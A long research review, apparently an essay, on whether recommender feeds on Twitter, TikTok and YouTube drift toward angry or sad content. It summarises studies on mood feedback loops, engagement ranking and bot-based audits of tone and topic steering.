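| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |

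The figures show how much higher the ratings were for the ranked feed than for the chronological one, in standard deviations. The gap was much larger for anger than for the other emotions, and among political tweets the gap in expressed anger was 0.75. But readers also felt happier with the ranked tweets, by 0.12. The ranking seems to have favoured emotional material in general, and angry material most of all. Milli and colleagues had reasoned that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, and so predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but only the prediction about happiness held up.

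For politics, the tweets that held people's attention were not the ones they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, but users rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Overall, they rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was happier than the engagement feed, and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less hostile, though mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own political side; attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. This is a rough guide to what a platform could do with all its tweets, because the researchers had only about twenty per user to choose from, and the engagement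 ranking had picked half of those.

The chronological baseline rules out the simple explanation that users see angry tweets because they follow angry people. But the baseline isn't fully independent of the ranking, because the ranking affects whom people follow, and authors may learn to write what it promotes. Both effects would make the chronological feed angrier, so the comparison would understate the ranking's influence.

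*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), a separate audit, found that the ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88% and amplified tweets that other users had engaged with. Angry tweets would gain from this if they attract more engagement than others, which could help explain the gap.

The Milli audit is good evidence about the tone of feeds on one platform at one time. It took a single snapshot of each ranked feed at a time, so it can't show whether anyone's feed was drifting. A preference for angry political tweets also doesn't imply a preference for sad videos. In 2023 Twitter predicted retweets and replies, among other responses, and people argue in replies. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok predicted watch time, likes and comments, which could favour different emotions.

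### Does a low mood lead to gloomier choices?

Mood could explain why one person's feed turns sad and another's doesn't, whereas the general appeal of negative content would tilt everybody's feed in roughly the same direction. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested whether people in a low mood choose negative web pages and whether those pages lower their mood further.

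The researchers began with two observational studies. In one, 287 people browsed as they liked for 20 minutes a day over five days. In the other, 447 people did so for 30 minutes on a single day. Participants handed over their browsing histories, and the researchers used a word dictionary to score how negative the text of the pages was. In both studies, people who read more negative pages reported more symptoms of poor mental health. The correlations were only about 0.13 and 0.14, so the negativity of the pages accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms.

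Many participants also rated their mood before and after browsing. Those who started happier read pages that were less negative, but the link was weak. A difference of one standard deviation in mood went with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the negativity of the pages. Both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reading negative pages went with a worse mood afterwards, even among people who had started equally happy.

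In a third study, Kelly and Sharot randomly assigned 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones, all taken from pages that people had visited in the first study. The negative pages lowered mood (standardised coefficient −0.50), a much larger effect than in the observational studies. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the group that had read negative pages chose pages that scored about 30% higher for negativity (0.034 against 0.026).

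Because people were assigned pages at random, this study shows that reading negative pages caused them to read more negative pages. Kelly and Sharot conclude that the worse mood was the reason. They may be right, but curiosity would produce the same result. Someone who has just read about a murder trial may look up the verdict, and that page will be negative because of its subject. The sad cat video was ambiguous in the same way. An experiment could reduce this ambiguity by changing people's mood with something unrelated to the pages, such as music.

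Other research suggests that low mood can lead people to media that worsens it or to media that improves it. *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026) describes a study of college students in which lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, while depressed or anxious students tended to choose media that might improve their mood. If a depressed student looks for comedy and watches it to the end, a recommender that learns from this will make the feed more cheerful.

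People may also choose some negative content by accident. In another experiment, Kelly and Sharot labelled search results to show whether each page tended to make readers feel better or worse. People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages. An autoplaying video feed has no such labels, and by the time viewers realise a video is sad, they have already added a few seconds of watch time.

### How much does a feed change someone's mood?

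In the best-known experiment on this question, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations, so small that only a very large sample could reveal them.

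The experiment became notorious because Facebook had not asked users for permission. The researchers treated acceptance of the company's general data policy, which everyone agrees to when they sign up, as informed consent. Critics objected that nobody reads such a policy as permission to manipulate their emotions. The journal later published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

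Because users were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the change in the feed caused the change in their words. But words are a weak measure of mood, since people may write more gloomily out of tact when their friends do, without feeling any worse. The treatment was also mild, because users still saw most of their normal feed. This probably explains much of the difference from Kelly and Sharot's third study, in which people read nothing but very negative pages and rated their mood immediately afterwards.

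There is some evidence from video too. Petrova (2026), in *Brief exposure to uplifting YouTube clips eases depressive feelings*, reports an experiment in which a few minutes of hopeful videos temporarily reduced feelings of depression. *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content* (2025) found that a week of short videos skewed towards positive or negative content changed people's behaviour and their brain activity while watching, and that the emotional effects differed sharply between the two. From these experiments, it is fairly safe to say that what people watch can change how they feel for a while, but it is much less certain whether the changes build up over months.

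### Depressive symptoms and the feeds people already have

Carole Leung of the University of Texas at Dallas and her colleagues studied personal feeds in a paper published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in June 2026 and summarised in epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026). Sixty young adults, mostly women and with an average age of 20, watched two sets of short videos while electrodes recorded their brain activity. TikTok or Instagram had recommended one set to that participant. The researchers collected the other set from newly created accounts, so it showed what the platforms recommend to new users.

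The clearest results concerned videos about friends and romantic partners, which made up about a fifth of the recommendations. Participants with more depressive symptoms had fewer positive videos of this kind in their own feeds, and more negative and neutral ones, even after the researchers accounted for sex and total screen time. While watching their own feeds, these participants also showed relatively more activity on the right side of the front of the brain, which the researchers read as a sign of negative emotional processing. They did not show this pattern with the strangers' videos, which makes it less likely that they react badly to all videos.

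The study can't show what caused what. A depressed person may linger on videos about loneliness, or a feed full of such videos may deepen the depression. A break-up could also both make someone miserable and lead them to videos about break-ups. Personal feeds were not worse for everyone. Averaged over all participants, the brain measure did not differ between the two sets, and people said they liked their own recommendations more. Because the study included only 60 psychology students, it is best treated as a pilot, which is how epocrates describes it.

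Much larger studies have followed young people over time, but they measure social media use, not the tone of what appears there. In *Pediatrics*, Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco and his colleagues reported on 11,279 American adolescents, aged 12 on average at the start, over five yearly assessments. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, explains that those with a social media account answered six questions each year about addiction-like use, such as failed attempts to cut back and irritability when they couldn't log on. Parents or caregivers reported on the adolescents' symptoms of depression and anxiety.

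During the middle teenage years, a rise in compulsive use tended to predict a later rise in depressive symptoms, and vice versa. The pattern was stronger among girls. No similar cycle appeared for anxiety.

Following the same teenagers over time shows the order of events, which a single survey can't. It also helps account for differences between them that stay the same from year to year, but not for causes that change, such as bullying that starts at 14, makes a girl depressed and keeps her checking her phone. One of the six questions asks about using social media to lift a bad mood. Someone who has more bad moods has more occasion to answer yes, so part of the link from depression to "compulsive use" could come from the questionnaire itself.

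An earlier study by Nagata's team followed nearly 12,000 children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. According to UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025), more time on social media predicted more depressive symptoms later, but more symptoms did not predict more time. The two studies are compatible, since the earlier one measured time spent by younger children and the other measured loss of control in older ones. Together they suggest that any cycle depends on age and on the kind of use.

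Short-video apps can harm mental health without showing people sad videos. *Flick, Click, and Sick*, a working paper, estimated the apps' effect on mental health using differences in early 4G coverage across Chinese cities and the launch of Douyin in 2016. It found harm equal to 80% of the psychological impact of unemployment. Some or all of that harm could come from lost sleep or less time with friends, which an endless feed of comedy would also cause.

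### The inner loop and the outer loop

These findings are relevant to two loops. In the inner loop, the user's taste and mood stay the same, and only the recommender's estimate of them changes. Someone who has always liked melancholy films watches a few sad videos, the recommender picks up the pattern, and the feed gets sadder. If the estimate is accurate, the feed stops getting sadder once it matches their taste, and they may be content with the result.

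In the outer loop, the user changes too. A sad feed lowers the user's mood, which leads them to linger on sadder videos, and the recommender responds by showing more of them. The recommender is then adapting to a taste that it is helping to create, as with the suggestible users in the model by Kalimeris and colleagues.

Whether the outer loop runs away depends on how much of a change comes back after one trip around it. Call this fraction $g$. If $g$ is below 1 and stays constant, then

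$$\text{total change} = \frac{\text{initial change}}{1-g}$$

Kelly and Sharot's third study gives a crude estimate of $g$ for web browsing. The negative pages were roughly 2.5 standard deviations more negative than average and shifted people's later choices by about 0.44, so $g$ is about 0.44 / 2.5, or 0.17. At that value, a nudge towards negative pages would grow to only about 1.2 times its original size. A recommender that tripled each shift in the user's choices would raise $g$ to about 0.52 and the total to 2.1 times the initial change. The recommender would have to multiply each shift nearly sixfold to create a runaway loop.

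This estimate is rough at best. It counts everything that happened after the negative pages as an effect of mood, which probably makes $g$ too high. But it also covers only one short session, and a person who opens an app thirty times a day has many more chances for the effects to add up. Still, the estimate suggests that mood alone would not send most people into a spiral, and that the recommender's amplification matters a great deal.

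The links in the outer loop have uneven support. Several randomised experiments show that negative content can lower mood, at least briefly, although the effect ranges from large to barely detectable. The link from low mood to gloomier choices is the weakest, since the observational results are marginal, the one experiment has another plausible explanation, and the student study found that depressed people often choose the opposite. None of these studies tracked the same people's moods, choices and feeds together, so the complete outer loop is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one. Leung's team is now collecting data on 13- to 16-year-olds, which could lead to a long-term study of how recommendations affect mood.

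The inner loop is easier to test because it doesn't need a person. Software can like or linger on sad videos according to a fixed rule, and it has no mood for the feed to change. If a test account's feed turns sadder than a control account's, the recommender's response to the behaviour is enough to explain the difference. But such an experiment can't measure whatever the outer loop adds for a human viewer.

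## Can a TikTok feed be steered by tone, or only by topic?

Le and colleagues tested TikTok feeds in their February 2025 study of AutoLike, a tool for auditing recommenders. An account that liked pet videos soon got about three times as many of them as a control account. Another that liked sad videos on every subject got no more sad videos than the control, but accounts that liked sad videos about a single subject, such as cats, did end up with sadder feeds. The results suggest that liking videos with a certain tone may shift the feed's tone only when those videos also share a topic, though each result comes from a single account.

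### An agent that learns to steer the feed

Le and colleagues wanted to give regulators and platform designers a way to measure how hard it is to get from a fresh feed to a given kind of content. They treated this as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the highest total reward over time. Their agent operates TikTok on an Android phone and can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost the current video.

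The agent represents each video by its topic and tone scores, rounded to the nearest tenth. A person sets the goal, such as (1, 1) for sad cat videos, and the reward grows as the feed gets closer to it. A video at (0.1, 0.1) is a straight-line distance of about 1.27 from that goal, and a video at (0.9, 0.8) is about 0.22 away. An action that moves the feed from the first video to the second therefore receives a high reward.

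The agent averages its rewards over time to learn which action works best for each kind of video. If the goal is self-harm content, for instance, the agent might learn that liking hopeful videos about mental health awareness brings the feed closer to that content. It also tries other actions at random, since one it has rarely used may work better.

Learning this way takes a lot of videos. With 11 values for each of the two scores, there are 121 kinds of video, and five actions make 605 combinations. Le and colleagues estimated about 30 seconds per video, so 1,000 videos would take more than eight hours and give the agent fewer than two tries per combination on average. TikTok also cut sessions short for suspected bot activity or too much watching. The researchers therefore ran a much simpler experiment.

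### The eight runs

The simpler version doesn't learn. It likes a video if the classifier's confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise skips it. The threshold was 0.5 for accounts that followed only a topic or only a tone, and 0.6 for accounts that followed both. Each run lasted at least 100 videos, with the aim that the account would like at least four of the last ten. The program then skipped 50 more videos to test whether the feed kept its new mix without further likes.

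Each run had its own account and started from a fresh feed. The control account skipped 200 videos in a row, and the researchers scored those videos for every topic and tone, so one account served as the baseline for all the others. The outcome measure was a running count of videos that passed the threshold, which for the test accounts is the number they liked during the first phase.

| What the account liked | Result compared with the control |
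|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | Baseline |
| Pets | About 3 times as many pet videos |
| Sports | About 2 times as many sports videos |
| Sad videos on any subject | No discernible difference in sad videos |
| Sad pets | 1.4 times as many sad videos overall |
| Sad cats | About 2.2 times as many sad videos overall |
| Sad weather | 1.5 to 2 times as many sad weather videos |
| Sad mental health | 2 times as many matching videos, rising to 3 times |

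The Pets and Sports accounts' feeds kept their new mix while the program skipped the last 50 videos. The Sad Mental Health account's feed covered many troubles, including body image, bereavement, depression and self-harm.

### Why topic might come first

Le and colleagues conjecture that TikTok personalises by topic before tone. If an account likes sad cat videos, TikTok can narrow its feed to a topic such as sick and dying pets, where nearly every video is sad, so the feed can become sadder even if TikTok doesn't detect sadness. Liking sad videos about many unrelated subjects gives TikTok no single topic to narrow the feed to.

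The size of the effects fits this idea, because cats are a narrower subject than pets and the Sad Cats account had the larger increase in sad videos. The Sad Mental Health result also fits, since much of that subject is already sad. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026), which covers 28,341 TikTok videos from Mental Health Awareness Month in 2023 and 2024, reports that emotionally charged topics often had negative videos. An account that liked every mental health video, whatever its mood, would probably also have seen more sad videos.

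The topic-first conjecture also explains why the Sad account did not get one of the saddest feeds, a result the earlier worked example would not predict. In that example, liking sad videos on every subject is the most efficient way to make a recommender favour sadness. A sad cat video adds (1, 1) to the profile and a sad video about something else adds (−1, 1). Together they make (0, 2), so the topics cancel out and only the tone remains. If TikTok's embedding had a strong, clean entry for tone, the Sad account should have had one of the saddest feeds. Its failure to get one is the best evidence for the conjecture, provided that its likes really went to sad videos.

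### Did the likes go to sad videos?

The classifier may have mislabelled many of the videos. When the researchers checked by hand, 78% of the videos it had labelled negative were negative. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed videos and false alarms, was 0.82 for negative videos and 0.72 for positive ones. For telling mental health videos from others, the F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.79. Only 75% of the transcripts were correct.

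More than half of the videos in that check were negative, which helped the classifier. In an ordinary feed with 30% negative videos, the same error rates would mean that nearly half of the Sad account's likes went to videos that weren't sad. In the worked example, where a sad video counts +1 for tone and a cheerful one −1, the two sets of likes would almost cancel out. A recommender that also learned from skips would get a clearer signal, because the account would skip few of the sad videos and about two thirds of the rest.

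The same problem with tone affected the Sad Cats account, but most of the videos it liked still featured cats. So a poor tone classifier could produce much of the pattern in the table even if TikTok's recommender is quite sensitive to mood. Sad song lyrics could distort the results further by raising the count of sad videos if TikTok responds to a like by recommending other videos with the same song.

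It is also possible that the likes were accurate but sadness is too diffuse a signal. A funeral, a lost cup final and a report from a war zone may all be sad, but different people watch them, so collaborative filtering would have little basis for placing them close together. This explanation is similar to the topic-first conjecture, but the two could be distinguished with longer runs. Enough likes should eventually reveal a weak signal common to sad videos, unless TikTok ignores tone altogether.

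### How long does TikTok need to learn a preference?

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how quickly TikTok responds to a user's interest in a topic. Between June and August 2024 they ran 42 bots, assigning 14 an interest in gaming, 14 an interest in food and 14 both. Most bots ran for about a week and watched 2,000 to 3,500 videos. They used a language model to classify whether each video matched the bot's interest, based on the video's description and hashtags. If it matched, the bot liked the video, rewatched it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the bot skipped the video after 5 to 10% of its length.

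The researchers used a statistical method to find the point at which matching videos became more frequent. On average this happened after about 66 videos for gaming, 140 for food and 93 for both. Matching videos made up 67% of everything the gaming group saw, 52% for the food group and 67% for the group with both interests. The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), also concludes that the reinforcement typically happens within the first 200 videos.

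By that standard, 100 videos is a short run. It was enough for pets and sports, but food bots needed 140 on average, even though they sent much stronger signals than a like. If TikTok learns tone half as fast as it learns food, the Sad account's run ended too early to show an effect.

Bots with two interests responded to gaming and food in the same way, but a model of their feeds estimated 49% gaming and only 18% food. Some bots saw more food than gaming, including one whose feed was 81% food and less than 1% gaming. When an account sends two signals at once, TikTok may follow one and largely neglect the other. If someone watches sad cat videos, TikTok could easily follow the interest in cats and neglect the sadness.

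*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), a replication of older audits, suggests that likes can be especially slow to take effect. Accounts that watched certain videos for longer got steadily more of them. For accounts that liked videos instead, the share of matching videos fell until about the 1,000th video, then rose. This finding may not apply to AutoLike. Mosnar and colleagues used TikTok's website, and most of the likes were missing when they later requested their accounts' data. Le and colleagues used the mobile app, and likes made there do appear in such data.

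Watch time could have obscured AutoLike's signal, though. The estimate of 30 seconds per video may include time spent watching part of the video, so the accounts may have lingered on videos before skipping them. Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time was the strongest signal, so some of those skips may have looked like interest.

### How much could be chance?

Le and colleagues report no significance tests, but a rough calculation is possible with invented counts. Suppose the control account saw 15 sad videos in 100. An account with 1.4 times as many, as in the Sad Pets result, would have seen 21. If both feeds were really the same and each video were an independent draw, a gap of six or more would occur over a quarter of the time. An account with 2.2 times as many, as in the Sad Cats result, would have seen 33, and a gap that large would occur well under 1% of the time. On these counts,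 the Sad Pets result could easily be luck, but the Sad Cats result would need another explanation.

One such explanation is that accounts differ even when they behave alike. Baumann and colleagues ran 14 food bots under the same rules, but the share of food in their feeds ranged from 36.5% to 85.5%. Some of that range reflects the dates of the runs, but two bots that started on the same day still finished at 50% and 75%, a ratio of about 1.5. This is larger than the Sad Pets effect, and it appeared in runs of more than 2,000 videos, where chance differences have more time to average out. Mosnar and colleagues also found that the hashtags in the feeds of control accounts with the same settings were only 11% similar on average, with a range of 2% to 28%.

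The control has a further problem, because skipping everything isn't neutral. An account that skips every pet video may get fewer of them than an account that has never reacted to one, which would make the threefold increase look too large. A fairer control for the Sad account would be one that likes the same number of videos, chosen at random. Baumann and colleagues tried to run bots without any interests, but TikTok removed them.

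The Sad and Sad Cats runs also differed in more than their subject. One had a higher threshold, and the timeline for the runs that combined topic and tone is labelled "w/ Pre-training", unlike the Sad run's. If pre-training gave the Sad Cats account a head start, the contrast between the two runs is less informative than it looks.

Researchers could reduce these problems by running many accounts per condition, or by starting several accounts with the same history. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduces account cloning, which duplicates a test account after an initial run. Researchers could then use one copy to like sad cat videos and another to like cheerful ones.

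### Can TikTok tell videos on one topic apart?

Two larger audits in 2026 looked at distinctions within a topic, although neither measured tone directly. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for help, such as "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the results. After that, each account followed one of three rules, regardless of what it had searched for: watch mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than usual, skip them and watch everything else for longer, or watch every video for about seven seconds.

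The rule determined how much mental health content appeared. This content reached about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched mental health videos longer, compared with 11 to 13% for those that skipped them and 16 to 20% for those that treated all videos alike. The first day's searches had little effect on these amounts but changed the mix. Among accounts that watched longer, those that had searched for distress got more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones, while those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones.

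Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats distress and help-seeking as broadly equivalent. That fairly describes the amounts of content but understates the difference in the mix, which appeared after two searches and a few minutes of viewing. TikTok evidently responded to something more specific than "mental health", though it may not have been mood. Videos about loneliness and videos of professional advice are almost separate subjects, so TikTok could have produced the difference by following narrow topics. Harmful videos also aren't necessarily sad, since "toxic positivity" was among the largest harmful categories. The labels were rough too, with F1 scores of about 0.65 for harmful videos and 0.64 for supportive ones.

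Political stance is a closer parallel to tone, because two videos can cover the same subject from opposite sides. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) studied stance with 68 accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. In one part of the audit, each of 32 accounts watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that took one side on US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. The accounts then scrolled for up to an hour a day over 15 days, and did the same with any matching videos and with cooking videos.

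On US politics, left-wing and right-wing accounts each got far more videos from their own side than from the other, and the differences were much too large to be chance. The balance stayed roughly stable over the 15 days. TikTok can therefore follow a preference within a topic, at least for politics. Tone may be harder to follow, because the same cat owner may post both a funny clip and a trip to the vet, whereas left-wing and right-wing videos tend to come from different creators and reach different audiences.

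The climate accounts give a reason not to read too much into AutoLike's null result. Over 15 days, TikTok showed the eight accounts a total of only six videos about climate change, although each had started by liking 25. TikTok can surely recognise climate change as a topic, since its search function supplied those 25 videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the platform may treat topics prone to misinformation differently, or that such videos may be less popular. Similarly, TikTok could recognise sad videos and still not serve more of them to somebody who likes them.

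### The comparison that is missing

The strongest claim about tone drift is that a person can like cat videos for the cats and have the rest of their feed turn sad. AutoLike's runs don't test this, because every account whose feed became sadder had selected videos for their sadness. The Pets account comes closest, but Le and colleagues counted only its pet videos and did not report how many videos in its feed were sad. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the Sad Pets account's 1.4-fold increase came from choosing sad videos and how much would have come from choosing pet videos alone.

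They also did not divide the extra sad videos into those about the chosen subject and those about other things. Say the control account saw 100 videos, of which 5 were about cats, and 20 were sad (2 about cats and 18 about other subjects). An increase of 2.2 times gives 44 sad videos, which could come about in very different ways:

| Feed of 100 videos | Sad cat videos | Sad videos on other subjects | Sad share of other subjects |
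|---|---|---|---|
| Control: 5 cats, 95 others | 2 | 18 | 19% |
| No spillover: 36 cats, 64 others | 32 | 12 | 19% |
| Strong spillover: 12 cats, 88 others | 11 | 33 | 38% |

Hieu Le, the study's first author, thinks the sad tone spilled over into other topics. In a June 2026 podcast interview, he said the Sad Cats account had started to get sadder videos in general, not only sad cats. The published ratios give this some support. Sad videos as a whole rose about 2.2 times, while videos that matched both topic and tone rose 1.5 to 2 times in most of the combined runs. If both ratios used matching baselines, sad videos on other subjects must have risen by at least 2.2 times. But the chart's baseline for topic is labelled "Pets", not "Cats", so the two ratios may not be comparable. A direct count of sad videos on other subjects would settle the question. Habib and Nithyanand's YouTube audit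 measured unrelated subjects separately.

Nobody appears to have repeated the AutoLike runs. In the interview, Le said the project was still in progress and needed hundreds or thousands more runs, with different locations, ages and starting interests. He had received requests for the code but had not yet released it. His next step is to train the agent on a simulated TikTok built from real users' data, which would be much faster than using the app. The simulation could help the agent learn to steer, but it would show spillover only if its model of TikTok included spillover, so the test for spillover would still have to run on TikTok itself.

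## Does a taste for angry or sad videos carry over to unrelated subjects?

On YouTube, a taste for angry videos appears to carry over slightly, and a taste for sad ones may not carry over at all. In January 2025, Habib and Nithyanand reported an audit with 560 test accounts. Some accounts sought out angry videos, and the recommendations beside the videos they picked scored 90% to 271% higher for anger than those shown to control accounts. The researchers also collected recommendations beside a fixed set of videos that no account had picked, where the largest increase in anger was about 14%.

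### How the accounts chose their videos

Each account signed in to YouTube and started from one video about news, fitness or gaming, or from one drawn at random from the whole platform. It requested the Up Next list, the 20 videos YouTube suggests beside the current one, skipped any without an English transcript, and scored the rest by their transcripts. It then added the highest-scoring video to its watch history, requested the list for that video, and continued until it had picked 100.

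The accounts followed seven selection rules. The anger rule favoured angry words. The grievance rule favoured words linked to sadness or grievance, so it is the closest match to a taste for sad cat videos. The group identity rule favoured words such as "we" and "they". The fourth rule selected the most negative transcript overall, and the fifth selected the most positive. The sixth selected the transcript with the highest proportion of the letter "h", and the seventh, used by the control accounts, was random selection.

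The letter rule is a clever control. An account that always picks the angriest video will get angry recommendations if YouTube recognises a taste for anger. It may also get them if YouTube merely recommends videos similar to the current one, because similar videos share much of their vocabulary. Nobody watches videos for the letter "h", so the letter rule shows how far a trait carries from one video to the next when no viewer cares about it. (The letter isn't perfectly meaningless. Stories about people are full of "he", "she" and "they", so the rule may favour some genres.)

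### The tone beside the videos they picked

The table shows how much higher the recommendations scored on each trait than the control accounts' did. The figures in brackets give the same gap in standard deviations, and "ns" marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Selection rule | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +138% (0.73) | +271% (1.11) | +116% (0.80) | +90% (0.48) |
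| Grievance | +60% (0.37) ns | +163% (0.61) | +148% (0.63) | +61% (0.33) ns |
| Group identity | +84% (0.83) | +74% (0.77) | +65% (0.81) | +55% (0.53) |
| Negativity | +77% (1.03) | +46% (0.70) | +55% (0.83) | +24% (0.30) ns |
| Positivity | +49% (0.50) | +41% (0.50) | +4% (0.06) ns | +46% (0.53) |
| Letter "h" | +32% (0.34) ns | +27% (0.29) ns | +25% (0.26) ns | +20% (0.48) |

The 138% increase is in how often angry words appeared, not in how many videos were angry. If the control accounts' recommendations contained 10 angry words in every 10,000, those of the anger accounts contained about 24.

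The percentages also make anger look more exceptional than it is. Angry words are rare, so a few more can double the score, while the letter "h" makes up a fairly stable share of English text. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison. For accounts that started from fitness videos, anger is still far ahead of the letter rule, at 1.11 against 0.29. For those that started from random videos, the two are level at 0.48, and grievance and negativity are lower. Unless the letter figure is a mistake, the feed responded no more clearly to a taste for anger than to a taste for the letter "h" when an account started from a random video.

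*YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, a preprint, found that recommendations also became more positive for cheerful accounts. Positivity rose by 41% to 49% for three of the four kinds of starting video, with gaming the exception. When the starting videos were random, positivity rose more than negativity did.

The gap for positivity also grew fastest. In the regression comparing how quickly the groups change, the anger accounts began 0.925 above the controls on a normalised scale, and the gap widened by 0.005 with each video. That adds 0.5 over 100 videos, so about two thirds of the final gap was there from the start. The positivity accounts began 0.434 above the controls, but their gap widened by 0.006 per video. For general negativity the rate was 0.002, the same as for the letter "h", and neither was significant. Habib and Nithyanand suggest that YouTube's estimate of an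 account's taste may become more certain as evidence builds up, or that a longer search may give an account more chances to encounter an extreme video, but they can't separate these explanations.

The anger accounts got angrier lists, but the angriest videos were only slightly more likely to be near the top. The correlation between a video's anger score and its position was between 0.04 and 0.08 for the anger accounts, and close to zero for the controls. Even the higher figure explains less than 1% of the variation in position.

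### The tone beside videos they had not picked

These increases are weak evidence of spillover, because an angry video may have other angry videos recommended beside it whoever is watching. The recommendations beside the fixed set of videos provide a more direct test. Requesting these recommendations did not add the fixed videos to an account's watch history, so each history still reflected a single taste. The table gives the differences from the control accounts.

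| Selection rule | News | Gaming | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +14.25% | +5.60% ns | +7.29% ns |
| Grievance | +0.05% ns | −5.03% ns | +6.20% ns |
| Group identity | +13.35% | +10.07% | +15.48% |
| Negativity | +6.15% | +11.87% | +5.56% |
| Positivity | +5.95% | −5.36% ns | +13.19% |
| Letter "h" | +1.59% ns | +2.07% ns | +2.13% ns |

The effect for anger is about a tenth of its former size or less. If the control accounts' recommendations contained 10 angry words in every 10,000, the anger accounts would now get about 11 in the news category, instead of 24. Grievance didn't reliably increase in any category, which fits the AutoLike account that liked sad videos on every subject and got no more of them than its control. But negativity, which includes sad words, rose in all three categories. Group identity, which isn't an emotion, carried over most consistently. In the random category,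 positivity rose more than anger or negativity.

Even the 14% increase may not be spillover to unrelated subjects. Suppose that 18 of the 20 videos beside a fixed news video are as angry as the control's, and the other two come from the subjects the account usually watches, where anger is 138% higher. The average then rises by 2 × 138% / 20, or about 14%, although the videos on other subjects are no angrier than the control's. The preprint reports no separate scores for videos on other subjects.

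The fixed videos weren't always unrelated to the account's interests either. They came from the same four categories as the starting videos, so a fixed news video would not be a new subject for an account that began with news. The preprint describes these results using both "News videos" and "random seeds", which leaves it unclear whether the categories refer to the fixed videos or the accounts' starting points. It gives no results for fitness, the category in which the anger accounts had shown the largest increase.

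In the random category, anger rose over time with a slope of 0.029 for the anger accounts and 0.024 for the control accounts, so most of the rise was unrelated to the accounts' tastes. In the news category, the slopes were 0.021 and 0.001, which is much stronger evidence that the feed was responding to the individual account.

### Why a list without any history could be angrier

Each time an account picked a video, Habib and Nithyanand also collected the recommendations YouTube gives signed-out users. The personalised list usually matched the account's taste less closely than the signed-out list did. They had expected the opposite, since YouTube could use the account's history as well as the current video. Excluding the letter rule, the signed-out list matched more closely in 17 of the 20 comparisons, significantly so in 14. For anger, the personalised lists scored 6% to 9% lower. The main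 exceptions were in news, where personalised lists scored about 12% higher for grievance and 4% higher for negativity.

In the news category, the anger accounts' personalised lists scored 138% above the control's and about 8% below the signed-out lists, so the signed-out lists were about 159% above the control's. A signed-out viewer who opened the same angry video would have seen slightly angrier recommendations than an account that had sought out anger throughout the experiment. Most of the increase must therefore come from the video being watched and from what other people watched along with it. The account's taste still matters because it determines which video is opened, but the next list can be angry even if YouTube hasn't learned that taste.

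This is strong evidence for one way a feed can become sadder or angrier, which is that the system recommends whatever other viewers of similar videos watch. Habib and Nithyanand infer that enough people watch emotional videos in succession for YouTube to detect the pattern.

They suggest that personal history may weaken the effect because YouTube also tries to keep recommendations varied and fresh. A simpler explanation is that YouTube may leave out videos an account has already watched. The anger accounts had watched the angriest video from every list, while the signed-out lists could still include those videos. If one watched video in a list of 20 were two and a half times as angry as the rest, replacing it with an ordinary one would lower the list's average by about 7%, within the observed range.

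Other audits also find that the current video can outweigh a long history. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, trained accounts on 32 obscure or 32 popular videos, then started each account from a single obscure or popular video. Switching the starting video between obscure and popular changed the average view count of the recommended videos by about 1.5 to 2.9 million, after allowing for differences between identical accounts, while switching all 32 training videos changed it by 0.8 to 1.8 million. The experiment used one obscure and one popular starting video, so the size of these effects could depend on those two.

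The Up Next list also adapts quickly when a viewer's habits change. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had accounts watch 30 or 120 videos from the histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right content. The accounts then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, the Up Next list had lost its far-right slant, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, and some far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos.

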